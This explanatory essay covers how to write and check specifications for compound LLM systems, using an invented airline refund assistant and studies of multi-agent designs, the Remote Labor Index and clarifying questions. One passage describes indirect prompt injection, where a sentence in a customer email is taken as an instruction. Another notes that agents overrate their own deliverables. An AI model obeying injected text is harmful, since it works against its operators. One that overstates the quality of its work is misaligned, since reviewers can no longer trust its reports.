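# Specifications for Reliable Compound LLM Systems: How to Write, Check and Test Them

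## What a specification is and what changes when software is built from language models

In engineering, a specification describes what a system or component must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether it does. A drawing of a bolt with its dimensions and tolerances is a specification, and so is a list of the voltages a technician should find at each point in a radio circuit. Programmers write specifications in many forms, from a page of ordinary English to a mathematical formula. *Generative AI for Specifications*, an article from Galois, a company that works on formal verification, distinguishes specification (what a system should do) from implementation (what it actually does) and verification (determining whether the two agree).

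Developers now build much software around large language models, which produce text in response to requests in ordinary language. Such software is quick to start building, but its behavior is hard to define precisely because the same request can produce different outputs and can often be read in several ways. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argued in *Specifications* that building with these models will become an engineering discipline only when each part of a system has a clear specification. Most of the terms used to judge that claim are older than language models.

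At a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, specialists in software engineering and formal methods found that they did not share a definition of "specification". Some took it to mean a description of a program's expected behavior, while others were ready to count nearly any software artifact, including code. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that the participants agreed to discuss a specification's properties instead, such as how formal or readable it is and what it is for. The definition above is likewise best read as a standard that real documents meet to different degrees.

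### What to do and how to check it

Stoica and colleagues divide a task's specification into two parts. The statement specification describes what the task should accomplish, and the solution specification describes how to check an output. A task needs both because a program written from a clear statement can still contain bugs. Either part is ambiguous if it is missing or allows more than one reading of what counts as correct. Each part can be clear or ambiguous, so there are four possible combinations.

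"Solve x³ − x = 0" is clear on both counts. The left side factors into x(x − 1)(x + 1), so the solutions are 0, 1 and −1, and anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. But substitution doesn't show whether an answer is complete. The answer "x = 1" passes the check even though it leaves out two solutions. A cubic equation has at most three solutions, so an answer is complete if it gives three different values that all pass.

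Stoica and colleagues argue that the question "Which is the longest river in the world?" has a clear statement but no usable check. A person who asks it probably does not know the answer, so cannot tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong. The paper assumes that an average user does the checking, but a geographer with reference tables would be better placed to do it. The question is also slightly less clear than the paper suggests, because the ranking of the Nile and the Amazon depends on which headwater counts as the source.

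The question "Will we have AGI by 2027?" is ambiguous, partly because people use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean different things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. This definition narrows the question, but someone would still have to decide which work counts and how to measure it before anybody could mark an answer right or wrong.

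It is harder to find an example of an ambiguous statement with a clear check. The paper's remaining example is a request to implement a software feature from a requirements document and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Stoica and colleagues note that both the statement and the check in this task can be clear or unclear, depending on how vague the document is and how much the tests cover. Their request for a Java program that counts occurrences of the word "The" in a file is a better example, because it doesn't say whether a lower-case "the" counts. If the user adds a few test files and the expected count for each, the check becomes mechanical even though the request can still be read two ways.

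This combination tends not to last. If one of the files contains the word with any other capitalization, such as "the", the expected count resolves the ambiguity. If none does, case-sensitive and case-insensitive programs both pass, so the user's check is clear but does not distinguish the right program from the wrong one.

### From a requirements document to a formula

Four familiar forms of specification differ in how much they leave open. The table below applies each to an invented airline's rule that customers who cancel soon after booking get a refund.

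| Form | The refund rule in this form | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements document | Customers who cancel within a day of booking get their money back. | Whether "a day" means 24 hours or the end of the calendar day; whether "their money" includes the booking fee |
| Unit test | For a $300 ticket booked at 10:00 and cancelled at 15:00 the same day, the program returns $300. | Every other ticket |
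| Contract | Before the program runs, the customer has paid for the ticket and has not flown. Afterwards, the refund lies between zero and the price paid. Throughout, total refunds on one ticket never exceed that price. | The right amount within the range |
| Formal specification | For every paid, unflown ticket with price p, booking time b and cancellation time c ≥ b: the refund is p if c − b ≤ 24 hours, and 0 otherwise. | Whether this is the rule the airline wants |

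A contract can include preconditions, which must hold before a component runs, postconditions, which must hold after it runs, and invariants, which must hold throughout. A contract can be quite loose. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a postcondition that requires a > b without stating the exact relation between a and b.

The scale is only approximate, because a unit test is exact about one input and doesn't cover any others, whereas a contract covers every input loosely. Projects therefore mix the forms. Concrete test cases are the most common kind of specification in engineering practice, according to Galois, and a single system may use every kind at once.

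Formal specifications use languages with an exact mathematical meaning, such as TLA+, Alloy and Lean. They make it possible to prove that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do for a program with unlimited inputs. In Coq, a system for writing machine-checked proofs, the formal description serves as the statement specification and the proof as the solution specification. These methods take a lot of labor, and Stoica and colleagues observe that engineers have mostly reserved them for work where failure would have severe consequences, such as chip design or the control of a nuclear reactor. For text editors and even databases, testing the common cases is enough, because a user can restart them after a crash.

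The last cell of the table shows a limit that more precision cannot remove. Bengio and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the system was built correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. A proof can settle the first question for the refund formula, but if the airline meant calendar days, the refunds will be wrong even though the proof is sound.

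### Ambiguity and randomness

A system is stochastic if it can give different outputs for the same input. Such a system can still have an exact specification, so being stochastic is different from being ambiguous. The two are easy to confuse, particularly in language models, which often show both.

Stoica and colleagues illustrate the point with the M/M/1 queue, a standard model of a single service counter. Customers arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one clerk serves them one at a time at an average rate μ. The gaps between arrivals and the service times follow exponential distributions, in which short times are common and long ones rare. Nobody can predict how long the next customer will take, but the long-run behavior is fixed. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the clerk is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time, and customers spend an average of 1/(μ − λ) in the system. (The paper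 labels this second quantity the mean serving time, but it also includes the wait; service alone averages 1/μ.) With 8 arrivals an hour and a clerk who can serve 10, the clerk is busy 80% of the time and the average visit lasts 30 minutes, including 24 minutes in line.

The reverse case, in which a program behaves consistently but the request was ambiguous, is just as common. A program that counts "The" without regard to case returns the same number every time it runs on the same file, even though the request could also have meant a case-sensitive count. Ambiguity is a property of the description, whereas randomness is a property of the program's behavior. Varying outputs also don't prove that a request was ambiguous. A request for the fastest driving route between two towns is clear, but it may have two correct answers if two routes take equally long.

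Randomness does change how checking works. Suppose a customer at the counter above takes 70 minutes. If the clerk serves people in order of arrival, about one visit in ten lasts at least that long even when the queue behaves exactly as specified, so one such visit doesn't show a fault. Checking the average requires a sample. If the queue meets its specification and we pick 100 customers from separate days, so that one person's delay does not affect another's, the average visit will fall within about six minutes of the specified 30 in 95% of samples. An average of 41 minutes would be strong evidence of a fault. With 400 customers the margin shrinks to about three minutes. One wrong output is enough to show that a deterministic program is faulty, but any conclusion about an average or a success rate depends on the sample size and has some chance of being wrong.

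A good check can also remove most of the randomness from a result. If a program generates candidate solutions at random and returns only one that passes a set of tests, every result passes those tests even though the search differs from run to run.

### Programs and prompts

A language model is a statistical model of text. It learns to do tasks from data, whereas conventional software follows hand-written instructions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Given an input text, called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves chance, which makes the model stochastic.

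Stoica and colleagues compare programming and prompting on a small task, sorting the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. In conventional programming, a developer writes a Python program that meets a written requirement, then runs the program on the list. With a language model, the user types one sentence asking for the numbers in ascending order, followed by the list. The model receives the task description and the input together, and there is no program.

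That saves a lot of work, and it changes when ambiguities are resolved. A developer has to resolve each one to write the code, which then applies the same choice to every later input. With a prompt, the model resolves them again on every call, perhaps differently, and the user may never learn that the prompt was ambiguous.

Neither version in the paper has a solution specification. A solution specification for sorting must require that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The list 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 is in ascending order but fails the second condition because one of the 1s is missing. The same check works whether a program or a language model produced the list.

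Putting the task and the input into one text also weakens the boundary between them. A customer's email inside a prompt may contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, among the security risks of AI agents. A sorting program doesn't have this weakness, because nothing in its input list can change the instruction to sort.

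Developers often take a middle course and ask a model to write a program, as in the request about "The". Once they save the program, they can test it like any other, and the model's randomness no longer matters. The request is still ambiguous, though, and the code fixes one interpretation of it. In "vibe coding", a person keeps prompting until the result seems acceptable. Chechik and colleagues treat the history of prompts and feedback as the specification in this case.

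### Compound systems and agents

Few products consist of a model alone. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as several model calls, a retriever (which fetches relevant documents) or outside tools. A component here is any part with its own inputs and outputs. One of the paper's examples is AlphaCode 2, a Google system that generates up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and filters them, partly by running the code.

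Developers add components mostly to give a model more information or to control what it does. They attach search because a model's knowledge stops at its training data, and filters because training cannot guarantee that a model will never produce a certain output. Zaharia and colleagues reported that, by early 2024, 60% of the language-model applications that staff at the data company Databricks had examined used some form of retrieval, and 30% chained several steps together.

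Somebody must also decide whether ordinary code fixes the order of the steps in advance or a model chooses it as it goes. If a model chooses, the system is an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it repeats a loop of planning how to make progress, acting through the available tools and observing the outcome. The solution specification already affects where agents succeed. The same paper finds that they work best in software engineering, where programs can verify the outputs and errors surface quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner.

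### The refund assistant

A constructed example will carry these terms through the later sections. The airline from the table above wants an assistant that answers refund requests and pays the valid ones. (A real airline, Air Canada, had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot had described wrongly.) The assistant has four components, and ordinary code runs them in this order:

1. A policy retriever searches the airline's rules and returns the passages that seem to bear on the customer's message.
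2. A drafting model takes the message, the booking record and those passages, and produces a reply with a proposed refund.
3. A checking model compares the draft with the passages and accepts or rejects it.
4. A payment tool, which is conventional software, sends the money if the checking model has accepted the draft.

The drafting model may produce a hallucination, a plausible but false output that the system presents as true. For example, it might promise a refund for any cancellation within 90 days when no such rule exists. The checking model is meant to catch such errors. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, from a format test to a proof. A language model used as a check is called an LLM judge, and it can make mistakes because it is also a language model. If the passages do not settle a case, the assistant can abstain, meaning it declines to answer or act, and pass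 the request to a member of staff.

Each run leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls and results. Traces matter most when something changes, such as when the airline installs a newer drafting model. If a request that used to succeed now fails after the change, that failure is called a regression.

In the basic layout, the assistant is a compound system without an agent. If the airline lets the drafting model decide when to search again, question the customer or call the payment tool, that model becomes an agent. The components are the same, but the order of steps can now differ from one request to the next.

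Either version is reliable if it behaves correctly and consistently over repeated runs and changing conditions. Average accuracy can hide inconsistency. One measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task. An assistant that handles a given request correctly nine times in ten has a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so if five customers send that request, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer.

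## The argument that reliable engineering depends on specifications

Stoica and colleagues build their case on the history of engineering. Carmakers and software companies did not grow only by making each product better, they argue. They also learned to assemble products from parts that different people could design, test and replace separately. Language models have mostly gone the other way. In 2024 a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so only a few companies could build one, and when it gave a wrong answer nobody could open it up and replace the faulty part. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

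1. Engineering fields have grown largely by combining reliable components into larger reliable systems.
2. Building such systems takes five properties: verifiability (engineers can check whether a system works), debuggability (they can find and fix what is wrong), modularity (they can divide a system into parts and join them), reusability (they can use parts that already exist) and automated decision making (the system can act without human supervision).
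3. All five properties depend on specifications of what each component should do and how to check its output.
4. Most tasks that people give to language models lack such specifications, partly because people state them in ordinary language.
5. With enough effort, people can make most of these tasks much less ambiguous.

The conclusion is that developers need better ways to write and check specifications if building with language models is to become an engineering discipline.

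The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that a system can't have these properties unless its components have clear specifications, and the weak reading is that each property becomes easier to achieve as the specifications improve. The weak reading is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much specification is worth writing.

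### The five properties in a query engine

The paper's running example is a query engine, the part of a database that answers questions about stored data. Suppose an airline employee asks for all bookings that customers in Leeds cancelled in March. A parser turns the query into a tree that represents its structure. An optimizer uses a catalog of the available tables to turn the tree into a plan, and an execution component carries out the plan.

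Many query plans give the same answer. A slow plan matches every booking with its customer and then keeps only the March cancellations from Leeds, while a faster one discards the irrelevant rows first. The optimizer may choose either, because its specification allows it to change a query's speed but never its result. Engineers can check this without knowing the right answer, by running the query with and without the optimization and comparing the two lists.

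Verifying a system requires a specification almost by definition, since nobody can judge whether it works correctly without some standard of correctness. But the standard can be partial. The comparison above, for example, tests one rule about the optimizer and leaves the rest of the engine untested.

If the engine returns the wrong bookings, an engineer inspects the tree, then the plan, then the execution, and narrows the search to a function and then to a few lines of code. This is quick because the engineer knows what each component should have produced. For systems built on language models, Stoica and colleagues suggest a slower method, which is to replace one component at a time and see how the whole system's score changes. This requires a measure of overall success but no specification for each component, so the strong reading overstates what debugging requires.

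Modularity lets one team write a compiler's parser while another writes the optimizer, provided they agree on the form of the syntax tree. Reusability lets them use an existing parser library instead of writing their own. A thin specification is often enough for reuse. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the website of Imperial College London's computing department, points out that programmers have always adopted libraries based on a short introduction, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions. Language models are an even clearer case. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that most applications already reuse hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude, although nobody can specify in advance what these models will answer.

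They respond that developers have had little success in combining such services into larger systems, and they blame the lack of clear specifications. That explanation is much less convincing now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are model instances working on parts of a task. Developers have evidently found ways to combine models at scale without first writing a precise specification for each one.

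The case for specifications is strongest for automated decision making. A query optimizer chooses plans without human review, and anti-lock brakes and automatic landing systems act faster than a person could. When a system runs unsupervised, nobody is there to step in if it fails. Even so, the optimizer's specification is exact only about the query's result. Optimizers sometimes choose slow plans, which engineers tolerate because a slow plan only delays the result. The same approach would suit the refund assistant. Its payment tool needs an exact upper limit on each refund, but the wording of its replies can vary.

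The choice of example favors the weak reading. The query engine has all five properties, but the paper concedes that databases are among the software that gets by with weaker specifications. By that account, the query engine usually lacks a complete specification.

Language-model systems may need more complete specifications than ordinary software does. A database crash is obvious, and a restart often fixes it. But if an airline's chatbot promises a refund under a rule that doesn't exist, the reply looks like any other, and the airline may have to pay. The reason for tolerating partial specifications in ordinary software therefore applies less well when errors look like correct output. This seems a better argument for the paper's program than the claim that all five properties require clear specifications.

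### Cars and assembly lines

Stoica and colleagues use the car industry as an example several times. Workers built early cars largely by hand, and a door from one Ford Model K would not fit another without adjustment. Between the first car in 1886 and the Model T in 1908, each generation was much better than the last, as with language models today. But they argue that the industry took off only when Ford began to build the Model T on an assembly line, which relied on standard parts.

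The comparison applies to replacing components. A factory can swap one door for another only because somebody has specified the dimensions and the permitted error. An airline that wants to replace its drafting model also needs a specification, but compliance is harder to check because no gauge can measure whether a paragraph states the refund policy correctly.

The argument is weaker for economic growth. The assembly line made each additional car cheaper to build, whereas another copy of a program already costs almost nothing. Detailed specifications may have been a result of the car industry's maturity as well as a cause of its growth, because carmakers had spent two decades learning what a good car was like by the time Ford standardized the Model T.

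Developers often start coding before the specification is complete. Jones (2026), in *Specification based programming*, describes a cycle in which a developer starts from an outline, writes code with a language model, updates the specification from the record of their conversation, and then generates the whole program again and tests it. Jones calls the demand for a complete specification before coding starts "the stuff of armchair project managers". This is compatible with the argument that reliable engineering depends on specifications, but in this cycle developers produce the specification as they work.

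### Three objections that the authors answer

One objection is that models have improved every year without much help from modular design, so developers could wait for the next one. Stoica and colleagues reply that even if models keep improving, the field would forgo the additional growth that modularity and reuse make possible. They are right where a better model can't supply what is missing. A model that never made a mistake would still lack the airline's definition of "a day", and it would still need a component to fetch the customer's booking. But their warning that the cost and opacity of large models could significantly slow progress was wrong for the two years that followed.

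A second objection is that people cooperate well in ordinary, ambiguous language, so language models should be able to as well. The paper responds that organizations grow by removing ambiguity. A growing company defines departments, reporting procedures and measurable goals. The paper also cites the army, which it calls the most scalable human organization, as having the strictest rules for communication and rank.

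That argument is convincing for large groups of strangers but less so for a small team, whose members fill gaps with shared experience and ask when they are unsure, as the paper describes. Someone who buys the milk every week doesn't need to be told the brand. The army example also supports discretion as well as precision. Many modern armies practice "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves much of the method to subordinates. They specify the radio procedure exactly but leave the route open. The lesson for a compound system is to be strict about what passes between components and about the result, which is a narrower aim than removing ambiguity everywhere.

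The third objection is that some tasks are ambiguous by nature. In the paper's counterexample, a person wants a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge at sunrise but has to let someone else choose it. The person would start to list requirements: pastel colors, realistic proportions, the sun rising from the direction of the city. These requirements were already in the person's head, and with effort most tasks can be made much clearer in the same way.

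This holds when people know what they want. But the paper also calls a request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style inherently ambiguous, because the user may not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one. Such tasks have no complete set of requirements to write down. A person can still check drafts and reject bad ones, but only by using their own judgment.

### When the specification is harder to write than the program

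*The Specification Spectrum* raises a problem it calls "specification inversion". Proving that a program is entirely correct requires first writing a complete and flawless formal specification, which for a messy real application can be longer and harder to write than the program. The programmer then has to be precise in the specification instead of in the code. Writing the specification first also means thinking it through all at once, whereas a programmer writing code by hand works it out gradually while coding.

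How much easier a specification is to write than the program depends on the task. A complete specification for sorting needs only two short conditions, while a fast sorting program is much harder to write. For an airline's refund rules, with their fare classes, waivers and national laws, a complete specification would contain nearly every decision in the program, so few developers would write both.

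The best reply is to specify only part of the behavior. With property-based testing, a developer states a rule that every output should satisfy, and a tool tries the program on thousands of generated inputs. This takes much less work than a proof and catches cases that nobody thought to write down as examples. But a partial check covers only the properties that somebody remembered to state. The essay's test for a sorting function checks only the order of the output, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

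In a comment on Jones's post, Pavel Gurov wrote that his team generates a specification once, adjusts it by hand and then rarely changes it, and that future models might follow a project's direction without an updated specification. Better models will probably infer more of what developers leave out. This is useful for routine choices, such as how to format a date, but risky where two sensible choices cost different amounts of money, because the team may not notice that the model made a choice.

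### One strong model or several parts

Stoica and colleagues list better accuracy first among the reasons to build systems from parts, followed by lower cost, faster improvement and easier use of ordinary software. However, a single strong model might do better than a carefully designed system of parts. Several studies from 2026 have tested this, mainly by comparing one agent with a group of agents that divide the work or debate the answer.

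In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reading, coding and other skills. Every design used GPT-4.1 and drew on the same set of tools. They ran the 3,302 tasks three times. They also ran 165 tasks once from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to search, inspect files and use tools over many steps.

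| Design | Correct on the ten benchmarks | Tokens per task on the ten benchmarks | Correct on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 | 35.8% |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts by an evolutionary search, beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks. It gave about 100 more correct answers per run, about 65 of them on one set of reasoning puzzles. Jarvis, which separates planning from execution, did poorly on the ten benchmarks but did best on GAIA, where it used fewer tokens than the single agent. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and newer models might divide work better or need to divide it less. Still, these results suggest that adding agents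 does not generally improve accuracy.

Theory supports the same conclusion. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) bases its argument on the data processing inequality. If one agent reads a document X and sends a message Y to a second agent, whose answer Z depends only on that message, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The second agent therefore can't recover what the first left out, and a team has no informational advantage over a single agent that uses its context perfectly and has the same reasoning budget. In the paper's tests on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. The theory also predicts that teams should become competitive when a single agent loses track of a long context or when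 the team uses more computation.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one agent can match the performance of a team built from copies of the same model by working through the team's roles in a single conversation. The single agent also needs less computation, because the model can reuse stored computation for text it has already read. The paper leaves open the case of teams that combine different models, since these can't share that stored computation.

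None of these studies compares clear specifications with vague ones. Even the single agent in Fu and colleagues' tests is a compound system, because it can run Python code and pass web searches to a helper. The results are evidence against splitting one model into many roles by default, but they provide little evidence against giving a model a search tool or a calculator, or against specifying what those tools do.

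A run of ChatEval on school mathematics problems supports the argument. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final output on 371 tasks and found that the later discussion corrected six wrong answers but turned 36 right ones into wrong ones. A query optimizer has an explicit rule against changing the result, which engineers can test, but ChatEval's later agents had no comparable rule. Such a rule would be harder to write for these agents because they are supposed to correct mistakes, but a developer could at least require a calculation that a program can rerun before a later agent replaces an earlier answer.

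Cost may be the better argument for compound systems. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, tested systems for object detection, question answering and mathematics. These came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single large models while cutting cost by up to 71% and delay by up to 60%. One design, the cascade, tries a cheap model first and calls a more expensive one only if a check rejects the answer.

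A cascade depends heavily on that check. In their tests, a small model solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the models needed for the rest cost up to 100 times as much. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per problem, and the expensive one costs 100 and is always right. With a perfect check, every answer is correct and the average cost is 1 + 0.22 × 100 = 23 units, a saving of 77%. If the check wrongly accepts half of the small model's errors, the average cost falls to 12 units but 11% of the answers are wrong, so comparing costs alone would favor the less accurate system.

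### What the Remote Labor Index shows

If AI needed better specifications to do useful work, agents should have stayed poor at commissioned projects with ordinary written briefs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 240 such projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data visualizations. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the brief and the input files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

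In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic. Evaluators found about 36% of the deliverables incomplete, including eight-second videos where the client wanted eight minutes. By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next-best model in its comparison.

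The projects and their briefs stayed the same over those 13 months, so clearer briefs can't explain the rise. Better models must account for much of it, along with more generous testing conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a limit of $30 per project in the original tests; by July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, and $150 for Claude Fable 5. The rise is strong evidence against the claim that progress requires better specifications.

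The Center found that checking also improved results. Because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, it added a second agent that examined each deliverable against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work. The system was making more use of the briefs, though they were no clearer than before.

The index also leaves out much of the difficulty that concerns Stoica and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues got the briefs and files from the professionals who had done the projects, and went back to them when something was missing. They also excluded work that required talking to the client. Clients often discover what they want during such conversations, so the agents started from better statement specifications than many freelancers get.

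People also supplied the solution specification. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed scoring list for each project, but some deliverables satisfied the items and still fell short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to an overall judgment by three evaluators, who agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that "a reasonable client" is a clear standard, because nearly every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement would be a much better test if the success rate were near 40%.

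Replacing the human evaluators with a model has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older agents, but it was far too lenient on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One deliverable from GPT-5.5 shows how such errors can arise. It included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

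The index's results show that agents can do a growing share of commissioned work from ordinary briefs, but clients cannot yet rely on them to decide which results are acceptable. At a success rate of 41.3%, a client who orders ten projects can expect about four good ones and has to inspect all ten to find them. This may still be worthwhile, because evaluators in the 2025 study took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a deliverable, while professionals had spent a median of 11.5 hours on a project. But the evaluators could compare each deliverable with a finished human version, which a real client would not have.

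## Stating the task so that it has one reading

The briefs in the Remote Labor Index were unusually complete, but most requests have gaps. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites an audit of bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, in which reviewers found 39% too vague to show what a successful solution would look like. Several methods can find and fill such gaps, each with its own drawbacks and ways of failing.

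### Comparing several outputs

When Stoica and colleagues asked a model for a program that counts "The", it wrote one that ignored case, although the capital letter suggests that the user may have wanted an exact match. The user would find out only by reading the code or noticing a wrong count. The researchers propose generating several programs from the same request and comparing the results. For a file containing "The dog saw the cat. The cat ran.", a case-sensitive program returns 2 and a case-insensitive one returns 3. The difference shows the user that the request didn't specify whether case matters, and the user can add "Make the comparison case-sensitive."

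For this to work, the test file has to contain the word both with and without the capital, and the sampled programs have to include both readings. If a model ignores case 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five programs all treat case the same way, and it takes 22 programs to bring that chance below 10%. Stoica and colleagues suggest increasing the randomness, rewording the request or using different models. Even then, every program might count only whole words, and the user would never learn that the request doesn't say whether to count the "The" in "Then".

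So agreement does not prove that a request is clear. Outputs can also differ when the request is clear, because one program has a bug, such as skipping a "The" before a comma, or because several answers are right, as with two equally fast routes. Somebody has to decide what caused each difference. Each extra output costs about as much as the first, so the method makes more sense for a prompt that will serve thousands of customers than for a single question.

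Agreement can also disappear when the model changes. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, then wrote prompts that stated some and left out others. In 41.1% of cases, models from 2024 and early 2025 met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, so comparing outputs would rarely have exposed the gap. But after a switch to another version in the same model family, success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim.

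### Questions, assumptions and shared rules

A model can also resolve an ambiguous request by sending the user a clarifying question. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" could refer to Venice, Italy and Paris, France or to Venice, California and Paris, Texas, and the traveler could drive or fly. A clarifying question settles this, but it delays the response and takes some of the user's attention. This method fails if the model doesn't detect the ambiguity or the user can't answer the question.

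Alternatively, the model can answer at once and state its assumptions, for example that the *flying* time between Venice, *Italy*, and Paris, *France*, is 1 hour 50 minutes. A user who meant to drive across the American Southwest can then correct it. This works better than asking a question when the guess is usually right and a wrong one does no harm. It works poorly for the refund assistant's payments, because the money may have been sent by the time the customer reads the assumption. A model can state only the assumptions it recognizes, and Stoica and colleagues note that models may need extra training to state their assumptions well.

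Shared rules remove some ambiguities without anyone having to ask. A soldier with orders for 11:00 knows it means the morning because the military uses the 24-hour clock. An airline can take its definitions of "fare" and "cancellation" from its conditions of carriage, so that each definition covers every later request. But somebody has to work out which rules apply to each case and check that the output follows them, which is difficult because most such rules are informal. Customers also don't use the airline's definitions, so one who writes "cancel" may mean "move to next week".

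When there is no shared context, Stoica and colleagues recommend the "stranger test", writing the prompt for someone who knows nothing about the writer's situation or preferences. This is hard because people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied 163 real requests for software changes. The requests averaged about 300 words, but still left an average of 4.5 points implicit that mattered to the implementation. One request described how a program wrongly removed spaces when it imported tab-separated files, but didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay exactly as it was.

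Coding agents completed an average of 31.5% of these tasks. For most combinations of agent and model, the most common reason for failure was missing a requirement that the task left implicit. Such failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, according to a model whose classifications matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases. The agents could not ask questions, so the study does not measure how much asking would have helped.

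Adding requirements to a prompt can also make a model follow each one less reliably. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Newer models probably follow 19 instructions more reliably, but a commercial prompt can contain many more. The researchers also searched automatically for the best subset of requirements to state. This cut the prompts' length by 41% to 45% and raised average accuracy by 3.8%, partly by dropping instructions that the model followed without being told. A developer who does this should keep the full list elsewhere and continue to test all of it, because the next model may not meet the omitted requirements.

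### How much clarifying questions help

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much asking questions helps agents on 500 coding problems. Agents received the full description, a shortened one, or the shortened one with instructions to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, which had the full description. Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% relative to the shortened description alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user was unusually helpful because it also had the names of the files that needed changes.

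That test required the agents to ask questions. When the researchers made questions optional and mixed full descriptions with shortened ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44% of the shortened descriptions. A prompt describing questions as critical to success reduced this to 18%. The same prompt had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked questions, and it led Claude Sonnet 3.5 to ask questions for 36% of the full descriptions.

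King and Flanigan started each problem with a short message from a simulated user, who could supply the remaining details in conversation. On average across four models, including GPT-5, a standard coding agent solved 32.9% of problems, an agent designed to ask questions solved 44.1%, and King and Flanigan's own agent solved 46.9%. Their agent lists the details it needs and marks each one "unknown" until the user provides it. It also cost less to run than the standard agent, at $0.38 per problem instead of $0.48, although these figures leave out the user's time. According to a study they cite, agents in real coding sessions asked for clarification only 1% to 2% of the time, while users corrected or rejected the agents' output 44% of the time.

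*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. Annotators put three to five gaps in each of 300 database and software tasks by removing details, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details and then with the gaps and a simulated human it could question.

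| Model | Database tasks, all details | Database tasks, model decides when to ask | Software tasks, all details | Software tasks, model decides when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
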